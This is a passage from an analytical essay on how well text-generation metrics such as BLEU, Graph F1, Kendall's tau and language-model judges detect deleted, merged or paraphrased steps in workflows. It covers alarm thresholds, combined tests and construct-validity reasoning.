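| Chain F1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| GLEU | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| BERTScore | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kendall's tau | 4.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Language-model judge | 1.9 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Graph F1 moves from near the bottom of the deletion column to the top, and BLEU drops from first to fourth. The top three are too close to rank because the published figures are rounded. BLEU's scores fall further than Graph F1's, but they also vary about twice as much between workflows with the same nominal damage.

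This ranking isn't definitive either, because the spread depends on the texts as well as the metric. If all the steps in the benchmark had the same number of words, BLEU's spread would probably shrink and its standardized drop would grow, although BLEU would be unchanged. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) instead standardizes the score changes within each metric. This shows which errors each metric responds to most, but it removes any overall difference in how strongly the metrics respond.

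None of these adjustments deals with specificity, but *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. It measures how much each metric varies between samples of undamaged human text, expresses the metric's response to an edit in those units, and subtracts its response to a heavy but harmless paraphrase. One version of MAUVE, a metric that compares whole collections of texts, responded almost as strongly to paraphrase (27.3) as to planted contradictions (27.6).

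Their units don't work for WorkflowPerturb, where an undamaged candidate is an exact copy of the reference and should always score 1.00, so there is no variation to divide by. Subtracting the paraphrase column of the last table from the deletion column still works, and leaves about 4 for Graph F1, about 2 for the judge and a little over 1 for BLEU. BLEU therefore falls behind the judge, even though it has the steepest raw response to deletion.

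### Which edits each metric can separate

The differences between perturbations at the same nominal rate are easier to interpret than the slopes, because each comparison stays within one metric. The table shows these differences at the 10%, 30% and 50% levels.

| Metric | Merging score minus deletion score | Paraphrase score minus merging score |
|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | −0.04, −0.10, −0.16 | 0.11, 0.25, 0.40 |
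| Chain F1 | −0.04, −0.10, −0.17 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.41 |
| BLEU | 0.08, 0.19, 0.22 | −0.02, −0.05, −0.01 |
| GLEU | 0.06, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.00, −0.03, −0.01 |
| BERTScore | −0.40, −0.32, −0.40 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.07, −0.15, −0.27 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.82 |
| Language-model judge | 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.58, 0.62 |

BLEU and the judge each fail to separate two kinds of edit that the other separates. The judge gives workflows with merged steps almost the same score as those with deleted steps, while BLEU scores the merged ones well above the others because most of the words survive a merge. BLEU averages 0.50 for workflows with half their steps paraphrased and 0.51 for those with half merged, while the judge gives them 0.99 and 0.37.

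GLEU follows the same pattern as BLEU, but Graph F1, Chain F1, BERTScore and tau give merging lower scores than deletion at every level. Scoring a workflow higher when a step is missing than when that step is joined to its neighbour is a serious flaw if merging loses nothing.

Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast in a very different kind of text, peer reviews. Deleting every other sentence lowered BLEU by 0.28 standard deviations, while having GPT-4o rephrase the whole review lowered it by 0.98. Their GPT-4o judge's score fell by 1.29 after the deletion and rose by 0.19 after the rephrasing.

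However, BLEU's side of the contrast depends on how the test is set up. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues found that rephrasing one set of peer-grading reviews raised BLEU by 0.68 standard deviations. Those reviews were not copies of the reference, so new wording could move them closer to it. In WorkflowPerturb, the candidate starts as a perfect match, so rewording can only make the match worse. Cutting the same peer-grading reviews to a small fraction of their length, a much heavier form of condensing than joining two steps, lowered BLEU by 2.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for deleting every other sentence.

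Using BLEU and the judge together may help identify how a text was changed. A high grade from the judge with a low BLEU score suggests rewording. If both are low, BLEU should help show whether steps are missing or merged. It distinguishes the two reasonably well when the amount of damage is known. If the scores were normally distributed, a 50% merge would get a higher BLEU score than a 50% deletion about 82% of the time, but a 10% merge would score higher than a 10% deletion only 66% of the time.

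In practice, nobody knows beforehand how much a text has been damaged. Workflows with 30% of their steps deleted average 0.52 on BLEU and 0.36 from the judge, and those with 50% of their steps merged average 0.51 and 0.37. A text that has lost about a third of its content therefore gets nearly the same two scores as one that may have lost nothing.

Counting words per step takes almost no computation and could help to distinguish deleted steps from merged ones. Deleting a step from the tea instructions leaves an average of five words per step, while joining two steps raises the average to 6.2. The increase would be smaller if the model condensed the steps as it merged them, as GPT-4o often seems to have done.

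### Alarm thresholds

Kanda and colleagues recommend a main metric, a supporting metric and a threshold for each perturbation:

| Perturbation | Main metric | Supporting metric | Alarm if the score is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Graph F1 or Chain F1 | Language-model judge | 0.75 |
| Merging | Kendall's tau | Graph F1 or Chain F1 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | BLEU or GLEU | BERTScore | 0.70 |

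They aimed to let 10% damage pass and flag 30% damage, so they set the thresholds using the main metric's averages at those levels. They then counted how often each main alarm would go off for individual workflows. The table gives the results for each kind and level of damage.

| Edit | Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 | Tau below 0.65 | BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deletion | 2.9% | 4.3% | 13.5% |
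| 30% deletion | 58.4% | 70.5% | 92.2% |
| 50% deletion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% merge | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| 30% merge | 77.9% | 89.7% | 40.5% |
| 50% merge | 99.9% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| 10% paraphrase | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% paraphrase | 9.8% | 1.4% | 58.8% |
| 50% paraphrase | 21.5% | 1.7% | 91.8% |

The structural alarm, which uses Graph or Chain F1, catches 58.4% of workflows with 30% of their steps deleted. It also wrongly flags 21.5% of sound workflows with half their steps reworded. The tau alarm catches 70.5% of the same deletions and wrongly flags 1.7% of the reworded workflows. On these figures, the tau alarm is the better choice for detecting deletions. To use it, though, a team would have to reproduce the tau that Kanda and colleagues calculated, and their printed formula doesn't allow that.

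Misses on this scale are expected when a threshold is close to the average score. If scores are spread evenly around their mean, a threshold set at the mean misses the half that lie above it. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold half a standard deviation above the mean catches about 69% of them. The tau threshold is half a standard deviation above the average for 30% deletions (0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.08), and it catches 70.5% of those cases.

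Another problem with the structural alarm is that short workflows can produce only a few different F1 scores. The next table shows Chain F1 after a 30% deletion in which every remaining step matches its original.

| Steps in the reference | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps deleted | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chain F1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Only the seven-step workflow scores below the 0.75 threshold. A six-step workflow, the median length in the benchmark, can lose a third of its steps without triggering an alarm. Five-step workflows score exactly 0.75, so rounding in the computer's arithmetic could determine whether they trigger one. Seven-step workflows make up at most 27% of the benchmark, so more than half of the alarms for 30% deletions must come from five-step workflows or from surviving steps that failed to match.

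A threshold of 0.85 would avoid this, because clean 10% deletions always score at least 0.89 and clean 30% deletions never score above 0.82. But it would also cause more false alarms. In a workflow of five or six steps, a single reworded step that fails to match gives an F1 of 0.80 or 0.83, and at least one such failure seems to occur in most of the 50% paraphrases. Their false-alarm rate could rise from 21.5% towards 59%. Better step matching would therefore improve this alarm more than any choice of threshold.

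Letting 10% damage pass is also questionable. At that level nearly every workflow has lost one whole step, and the structural alarm flags only 2.9% of them. The tea instructions without the pouring step score 0.91 and pass comfortably. This may be acceptable for a team that mostly worries about large regressions, but people usually check completeness because one missing step can ruin a procedure.

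How much the false alarms matter depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose a team regenerates 1,000 workflows, of which 50 have lost 30% of their steps and 950 are sound but heavily reworded. The structural alarm would flag 29 of the faulty workflows and 204 of the sound ones, so about seven in eight flags would be false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that when language-model judges evaluated an educational AI product, only 24 of their 4,002 flags were correct. After recalibration, 43 of 88 were correct. All 20 of the remaining flags for incomplete answers were false, while all 14 for truncated answers were correct.

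### Requiring two alarms to agree

Kanda and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by acting only when the main and supporting metrics both fall below their thresholds. Medical researchers have studied the same rule for diagnostic tests. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that if two tests make their errors independently, then

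joint detection rate = D₁ × D₂ and joint false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂,

where D and F are the rates for each test alone. Both products are smaller than either of their factors (unless a rate is 0 or 1), so the rule removes false alarms at the price of more misses. Acting when either test is positive has the opposite effect.

Two metrics that score the same text are unlikely to be independent, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* stresses that joint rates depend directly on how strongly the results are correlated. Whatever the correlation, the joint detection rate can't exceed the lower of the two rates, and *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives D₁ + D₂ − 1 as the minimum. If a team required the structural and tau alarms to agree, it would catch between 29% and 58% of the 30% deletions, with false alarms for at most 1.7% of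 heavy paraphrases. Tau alone catches 70.5% of the deletions with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, so the possible reduction in false alarms would not justify the additional missed deletions.

The recommended partner for the structural alarm is the judge. Kanda and colleagues don't publish how often it would go off, but their averages are enough to set limits. By Cantelli's inequality, at most

σ² / (σ² + k²)

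of any set of scores can lie a distance k or more to one side of the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose the judge's threshold is also 0.75. Its scores for 30% deletions have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so no more than about 5% can reach the threshold. For 50% paraphrases the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.05, so again no more than about 5% can fall below it.

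Requiring both alarms would therefore cut false alarms on heavy paraphrases from 21.5% to 5% or less, while detection would fall from 58.4% to about 53% at worst. I would prefer this to using the structural alarm alone. The judge alone would be better still, with at least 95% detection and the same limit on false alarms. It would also flag many workflows with a single missing step, which could be useful, but it would flag many harmless merges as well. The 5% limit may be optimistic, because GPT-4o was grading rewordings it had mostly written itself.

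The main argument for keeping the structural alarm is cost. Kanda and colleagues suggest using the cheaper metrics as a filter and reserving the judge for ambiguous cases. Calling the judge only after a structural alarm would give the same results as running both every time and flagging a workflow only when both flag it, as Böttcher and colleagues show for medical tests given in sequence. Judging all 1,000 workflows in the earlier example would cost $15 to $30, at three calls per workflow and the quoted price of $0.005 to $0.01 per call. Judging only the 233 flagged by the structural alarm would save $12 to $23, but 21 of the 50 faulty workflows would never reach the judge.

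## What these tests can and cannot show about validity

A deletion test can rule out a metric as a measure of completeness far more easily than it can support one. Kendall's tau in its usual form stays at 1.00 when steps are deleted, so it doesn't measure completeness. A metric that falls has met only a minimum requirement, which many scores unrelated to completeness also meet.

### Word count as a counterexample

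A simple metric could divide a text's word count by the reference's and cap the score at 1. The tea instructions' score would then fall steadily, to 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50 after one, two and three deletions. On WorkflowPerturb, if the steps are of similar length, this metric would have a sensitivity to deletion of about 0.96, close to the 1 that the target scores imply. Of the seven metrics that Kanda and colleagues tested, only GLEU comes as close, and none comes closer.

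Adding paraphrasing as a harmless edit doesn't reveal that word count is a poor metric either. Rewording step 5 of the tea instructions leaves the total at 30 words, so the score stays at 1.00. In the worked example that GPT-4o received for paraphrasing, both reworded steps gain a word, so the score would again stay at its maximum. Word count would therefore respond strongly to deletion and hardly at all to paraphrasing, as only tau and the language-model judge do among the seven real metrics. It would even give the maximum score to steps joined with "and".

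Adding filler reveals the flaw in this hypothetical word-count metric, as it does with a judge that prefers long texts. If five irrelevant words replace the pouring step, the score returns to 1.00. The problem also affects BLEU, because most of the fall in its score under deletion comes from its brevity penalty.

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how little a pass may be worth:

odds of validity after a pass = odds before × P(pass if valid) / P(pass if invalid).

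Suppose a metric has a 50% chance of being valid, and a valid metric always passes. If 90% of invalid metrics would also pass, a pass raises that chance to only 53%. If 10% would, a pass raises it to 91%. A tester can therefore learn more from one test that invalid metrics tend to fail than from several that nearly every metric passes. He and colleagues' truncation test on news translations was an easy one, since every metric passed it.

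### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with their own tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend a test of something that nobody can observe directly. An employer who uses a block puzzle to predict job performance can compare the scores with later performance. A psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety cannot make that kind of comparison, because no single behaviour is anxiety. Construct validation is meant for qualities like anxiety, which no available criterion fully defines.

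Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting that correlation requires no further justification, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates with ratings of tenseness by students' fraternity brothers (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). It hardly correlates at all with social class or vocational aims, which matters just as much because it counts against ambition as the explanation.

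BLEU falls by 0.21 when a workflow loses 10% of its steps. This could be because BLEU measures completeness or because it measures length. More deletion tests can't decide between these interpretations, because both predict that the score will fall.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a test can match an expected difference too closely. They expect a test of attitudes to the church to give churchgoers and non-churchgoers different scores, and it would count heavily against the test if it didn't. But the groups should overlap, since some people attend without enthusiasm. An intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would likewise be suspect. By this reasoning, a metric that matched the share of deleted steps exactly should worry a tester, because it would be counting steps without regard to their importance. It would score the loss of the milk the same as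 the loss of the hot water, since each is one step out of six.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of the same quality fail to correlate, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the quality itself. Similarly, a score that doesn't change after a deletion is ambiguous until the tester has checked that the text no longer contains the deleted information. Some of the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues edited still contained the deleted fact under another heading, so a judge that passed them may have been right. The fault can also lie in the program that runs the metric, as when BERTScore rose between the 30% and 50% deletion levels because of how the program paired the steps.

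### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality, and discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement with measures of other qualities. To get both, a researcher measures several qualities by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different qualities, even when those share a method.

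Real tests often fail this requirement. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a 1936 study of a social intelligence test with subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the mental alertness subtest that used the same kind of task. The scores depended more on the kind of task than on social intelligence, and the study gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

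WorkflowPerturb allows a rough version of this check. It reports nine averages for each metric, one for each combination of perturbation and level. The next table gives the correlations across these nine averages for some pairs of metrics.

| Pair of metrics | Correlation across the nine averages |
|---|---|
| BLEU and GLEU | 0.99 |
| Kendall's tau and Graph F1 | 0.96 |
| Kendall's tau and the judge | 0.91 |
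| Graph F1 and the judge | 0.79 |
| BLEU and the judge | 0.44 |

The highest agreement, between BLEU and GLEU, tells us the least about validity. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and only agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. BLEU and GLEU count the same word sequences, so they would agree even if both measured the wrong thing. Tau and the judge work very differently, so their agreement is better evidence that they respond to a real property of the workflows.

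Tau is meant to measure order, but its scores can't be responding to order here. It correlates at 0.96 with Graph F1, so these data hardly distinguish "order" from "steps that match", a problem similar to the one with social intelligence. The choice of perturbations explains much of this. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reordering, added or duplicated steps, wrong dependencies, or the wrong choice of tool. Without reordered workflows, the benchmark could not separate an order metric from a completeness metric. Correlations between averages also tend to be higher than correlations between individual texts, so a proper correlation matrix would use the scores of single workflows.

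### What each cell of the table can show

A table of metrics against perturbations therefore contains several kinds of evidence. A large drop supports a metric's validity in some columns and counts against it in others. The next table shows this for a score interpreted as a measure of completeness, using word count as the example.

| Edit to the tea instructions | Right response | Word count | What the result can establish |
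|---|---|---|---|
| Step deleted | Fall | 0.83 | No fall refutes the score; a fall is weak convergent evidence |
| Step replaced by equally long filler | Fall | 1.00 | A fall rules out length as the whole explanation |
| Filler added to the intact text | No change | 1.00 | Discriminant evidence about a preference for length |
| Step reworded | No change | 1.00 | Discriminant evidence about wording |
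| Steps put in a different order | No change | 1.00 | Discriminant evidence about order |
| Steps joined | Disputed | 1.00 | Nothing, until someone decides what the score is for |

Word count fails only the test in the second row, where filler replaces a step. It passes even when a tester pads the intact text, because the score can't exceed 1. A tester who ran only the other tests would have no reason to reject word count.

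WorkflowPerturb tests seven metrics on workflows with deleted, paraphrased or merged steps. The deletion results can refute a metric but can support it only weakly. The paraphrase results can show that a metric responds to wording. BLEU fails this test because it scores workflows with 30% of their steps missing slightly above sound workflows with half their steps reworded. The merging results are evidence about completeness only for readers who have already decided how a metric should treat merged steps, which is disputed.

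Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, filled in some of the missing rows for machine translation. They used two systems' translations of English documents into French, Spanish and German, and altered about a fifth of the sentences in each translation. Some edits removed sentences and others repeated them. A harmless edit split a sentence at a comma, which is roughly the reverse of merging. The researchers counted how often each of eight metrics scored the original above the altered version. When the edit is harmless, a metric with no preference should score the original higher about half the time.

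When the metrics scored one sentence at a time, nearly all of them scored the original higher than the version with missing sentences in 90% to 100% of cases. But BLEU, BERTScore and chrF, which compares sequences of characters, also scored the original higher than the harmlessly split version in 95% to 97% of cases. Removing a sentence leaves others paired with sentences they don't translate, and splitting one may have a similar effect. If so, these three metrics were penalizing misaligned sentences whether or not anything was missing, and their results on the deleted sentences don't show that they detect omissions.

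Repeating sentences exposed a different fault. MetricX-24-QE, a trained metric that uses no reference, gave the version with duplicates a higher score more than half the time when it scored single sentences. Dahan and colleagues think its scores conflate length with the severity of errors because of how it was trained. The bias disappeared when it scored three sentences at a time. A test that only deleted content would have missed this fault, because the longer text is always the better one in such a test.

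A judge running on GPT-4o-mini preferred the complete translation in 93% of cases when it read three sentences at a time, but in only 75% when it read nine. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than the judge's designers recommend, so the drop might be smaller with a better model.

### Agreement with people

If perturbation tests measure something useful, metrics that do well on them should also agree with human ratings of real outputs. The evidence for this is mixed. BLEU passed every translation test that He and colleagues ran, while several newer metrics built on language models failed some of them. BERTScore's F1, for example, did not fall when summaries lost their endings. Yet metrics built on language models agree with human ratings better than BLEU does.

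These results can be reconciled because the tests and human ratings pose different problems for a metric. Every test damaged the text, and a metric passed if its average score fell as the damage grew, so a metric that penalized any departure from the original wording would do very well. But two good translations may share few words, and to match human ratings of real translations, a metric must avoid penalizing that difference. BLEU does this badly, and tests that only damage text can't reveal the weakness. He and colleagues present their tests as a complement to human ratings. They treat a failure as a sign that a metric needs work on one particular point, but they don't treat a perfect record as a recommendation.

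A metric that does better on these tests sometimes also agrees better with people. Of the versions of MAUVE that He and colleagues compared, the one built on the ELECTRA model passed the tests that the others failed, and it also agreed best with human judgments.

Sai and colleagues compared metrics with people on the perturbations themselves. They wrote 34 templates for editing texts across six tasks, most of them damaging one quality at a time and some harmless, and applied 25 metrics to the results. Fifteen annotators said how much they would lower their score on seeing each kind of fault. The researchers then took, for each metric and template,

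deviation = drop in the human score − drop in the metric's score.

A good metric would have deviations near zero. The deviations were generally not near zero, and Sai and colleagues conclude that the metrics miss the nuances of particular tasks.

Two of the templates concern omissions directly: one drops the names of people, places and organizations, and the other drops question words. Overlap metrics struggle with the second, as the question "when does the library close on Sunday evenings" illustrates. Deleting "evenings" leaves nearly the same question, but deleting "when" leaves a different one. Both versions keep seven of the original eight words in unbroken order, so BLEU is exp(−1/7) = 0.87 for both, and GLEU is 22/26 = 0.85 for both. No rescaling could bring both scores into line with human opinion, because people would penalize the two deletions differently and rescaling would still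 give them the same score.

The annotators gave one penalty per template, not per text, so the study can't show whether a metric distinguishes an important name from a trivial one. But they knew what the fault was, so the study avoids a common weakness of human ratings, which is that raters overlook faults. When raters have to find omissions themselves, as the physicians did in the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, they can miss some, so a metric's score can be correct even when it differs from theirs.

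Cronbach and Meehl describe how a measure can become more trusted than the judgements that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Metrics for missing content are far less established, but even for them, human ratings are evidence of validity and don't settle the question. Sai and colleagues found very little correlation between human scores for fluency and for coverage of the data when systems turned tables into prose, so agreement with one overall rating is weak evidence that a metric measures completeness.

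### Ranking metrics by synthetic damage

Eigler and colleagues asked whether a tester could skip the human ratings altogether. They used seven metrics, most with several settings, and calculated two correlations for each version. One is between its scores and human ratings of real outputs. The other is between its scores and the damage levels of texts that a language model had deliberately made worse, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They then compared the two resulting lists:

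meta-correlation = ρ(correlations with people, correlations with damage),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that synthetic damage puts the metrics in exactly the same order as human ratings do. Each of the three models that damaged the texts did so with and without worked examples in the prompt, so there are six results for every dataset.

| Task and dataset | Lowest | Highest |
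|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian (CUS-QA) | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| The same questions in English | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| English reading comprehension (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summaries (RoSE) | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, four other language pairs | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The high agreement for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation is partly an artefact. The standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, so both methods rank ROUGE last on Ukrainian text, and their rankings would agree fairly well however they ordered the other metrics. For the other translation results, agreement is too low to use in choosing a metric.

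Summaries are the most relevant case because the human ratings in RoSE are based on which individual facts a summary contains, and the prompts for damaging summaries also specify what share of the facts should survive. Yet with worked examples in the prompt, the meta-correlation was 0.04 (almost no agreement) when Llama 3.3 70B damaged the summaries and 0.83 (strong agreement) when Qwen 3 30B did. A team that used only one of these models would have reached a conclusion about its metrics that depended largely on its choice. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference, but the researchers checked this only on the Czech questions, where the results were already good.

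In this study, BLEU has low or even negative correlations on both the synthetic test and the human ratings, especially when it uses longer word sequences. In the 2022 tests, it had a perfect record. One likely reason for the difference is that the mildest level of damage in this study is a paraphrase. A metric that penalizes every change of wording gives these sound texts low scores, which makes its ranking less accurate. The tasks and languages also differ, so this comparison can't prove that tests should include harmless edits, but it is consistent with that argument.

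### Objections to the tests, and some replies

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that systems make on their own. He et al. concede that their synthetic errors cover real ones poorly. Kanda et al. partly address this by basing their perturbations on more than two years of running LLEXUS, a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling incidents. Engineers using it have to compare each regenerated workflow with an approved one. The kinds of error are therefore realistic, but their frequency and combinations may not be. For example, a real omission may come with an invented step or a longer explanation elsewhere. In clinical notes, the thresholds set on planted errors did not transfer.

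This objection weakens favourable results more than unfavourable ones. A metric that detects a whole step cleanly removed from a copy of the reference may well do worse when the rest of the text has changed too, but a metric that misses the clean deletion is unlikely to do better.

A second difficulty is that the benchmark counts all steps equally. Random deletion makes this right on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a "30%" copy is worse than a "10%" copy of the same workflow, because GPT-4o made each copy separately from the intact original. One copy of the tea text could lose only the pouring step while another lost the last two steps, and the second would still produce some kind of tea. Nested deletions would fix this. If the copy missing two steps lacks the step missing from the other copy, plus one more, it can't be more complete however the steps are weighted. The tester could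 then check the order of the scores without agreeing on weights.

Kanda and colleagues also never ran the damaged workflows, and they think calibration should come before tests of execution. That order is reasonable for deletions, since a reader can usually tell that a missing step matters. It is harder to justify for merging, because the right score depends on what happens when the workflow runs.

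In WorkflowPerturb, GPT-4o both produced most of the damage and judged it. Models can give better scores to text like their own, as He and colleagues showed with metrics that score a text by the probability a model assigns to it. The small and medium versions of GPT-2 each scored their own text better than text from the largest version, which should write best. Those metrics work differently from asking a judge for a grade, but Eigler and colleagues consider circularity critical mainly when the judge and the generator are the same model, as they are in WorkflowPerturb.

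Favouritism should raise grades, however, so it can explain the judge's high scores for paraphrases but not its low scores for deletions. The objection therefore does less to weaken the evidence that the judge detects missing steps than the evidence that rewording doesn't affect its scores.

The last objection is that the designers chose the target scores. For deletion, word count would miss the three targets by an average of about 0.05, roughly level with Graph F1 (0.06) and better than everything else. The judge would come last at 0.26, even though it is the only one instructed to consider how important a missing step is. Cronbach and Meehl note that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is supposed to check, and that seems true of these targets.

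### A stronger test

Most of these problems have practical remedies, some of which would make the test simpler. A program can delete lines from a numbered list at random, in nested sets, and can join neighbouring lines with "and". The results then don't depend on which steps a model tends to cut or how freely it condenses them. Only the paraphrases and filler need to be written by a person or by a model from a different family than the judges.

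Each reference would then have at least seven versions: intact, reworded, padded, reordered, merged, with one or more steps deleted, and with the same steps deleted but the remaining ones lengthened to restore the word count.

People would rate how much the damage to each text matters, with the change pointed out so that they can't miss it. They should follow written criteria and rate individual texts rather than kinds of error. Several people should rate each text, so that the tester knows how far they agree before using their average rating as a target.

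With those ratings, the tester can separate the possible reasons for a fall in score by fitting

score = b₀ + b₁ × severity + b₂ × length + b₃ × rewording.

A measure of completeness should have a clearly negative b₁, with b₂ and b₃ near zero. For word count, only b₂ would differ from zero. WorkflowPerturb can't support this analysis properly because severity rises and length falls almost together in its deletions, so the equation can't separate their effects on the score. The versions with restored length remove that correlation. A straight line would still hide a plateau like the judge's, so the tester should also look at the average score at each level of severity.

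Running the workflows could test the scores without relying on anyone's opinion. ALFWorld, one of the two largest sources of WorkflowPerturb's references, comes from a simulated household in which a program can check whether an agent has completed a task. Researchers could give an agent the intact, shortened and merged workflows and compare its success rates. A capable agent might fill in a missing step, so they should also test one that carries out only the written steps. If both agents complete the merged workflows as often as the intact ones, it is a mistake to score the merged ones lower when agents like these will run them. If only the literal agent does worse, the right score depends on which kind of agent will run the workflow.

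The judges should come from several developers, since Kanda and colleagues used judges from only one and the size of a drop varies so much between models. Eight versions of 200 workflows make 1,600 texts. With three calls per text, at the prices Kanda and colleagues quote, one judge would cost between $24 and $48. The human ratings would cost far more, but they could be reused to test any later metric on the same texts.

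Finally, the tester should try the metrics that passed the earlier tests on real outputs, where any omissions occurred naturally. The tester should set the thresholds for flagging omissions on one part of these outputs and measure the error rates on another. The sample needs enough complete outputs as well as faulty ones, because most texts scored in everyday use will have nothing missing.
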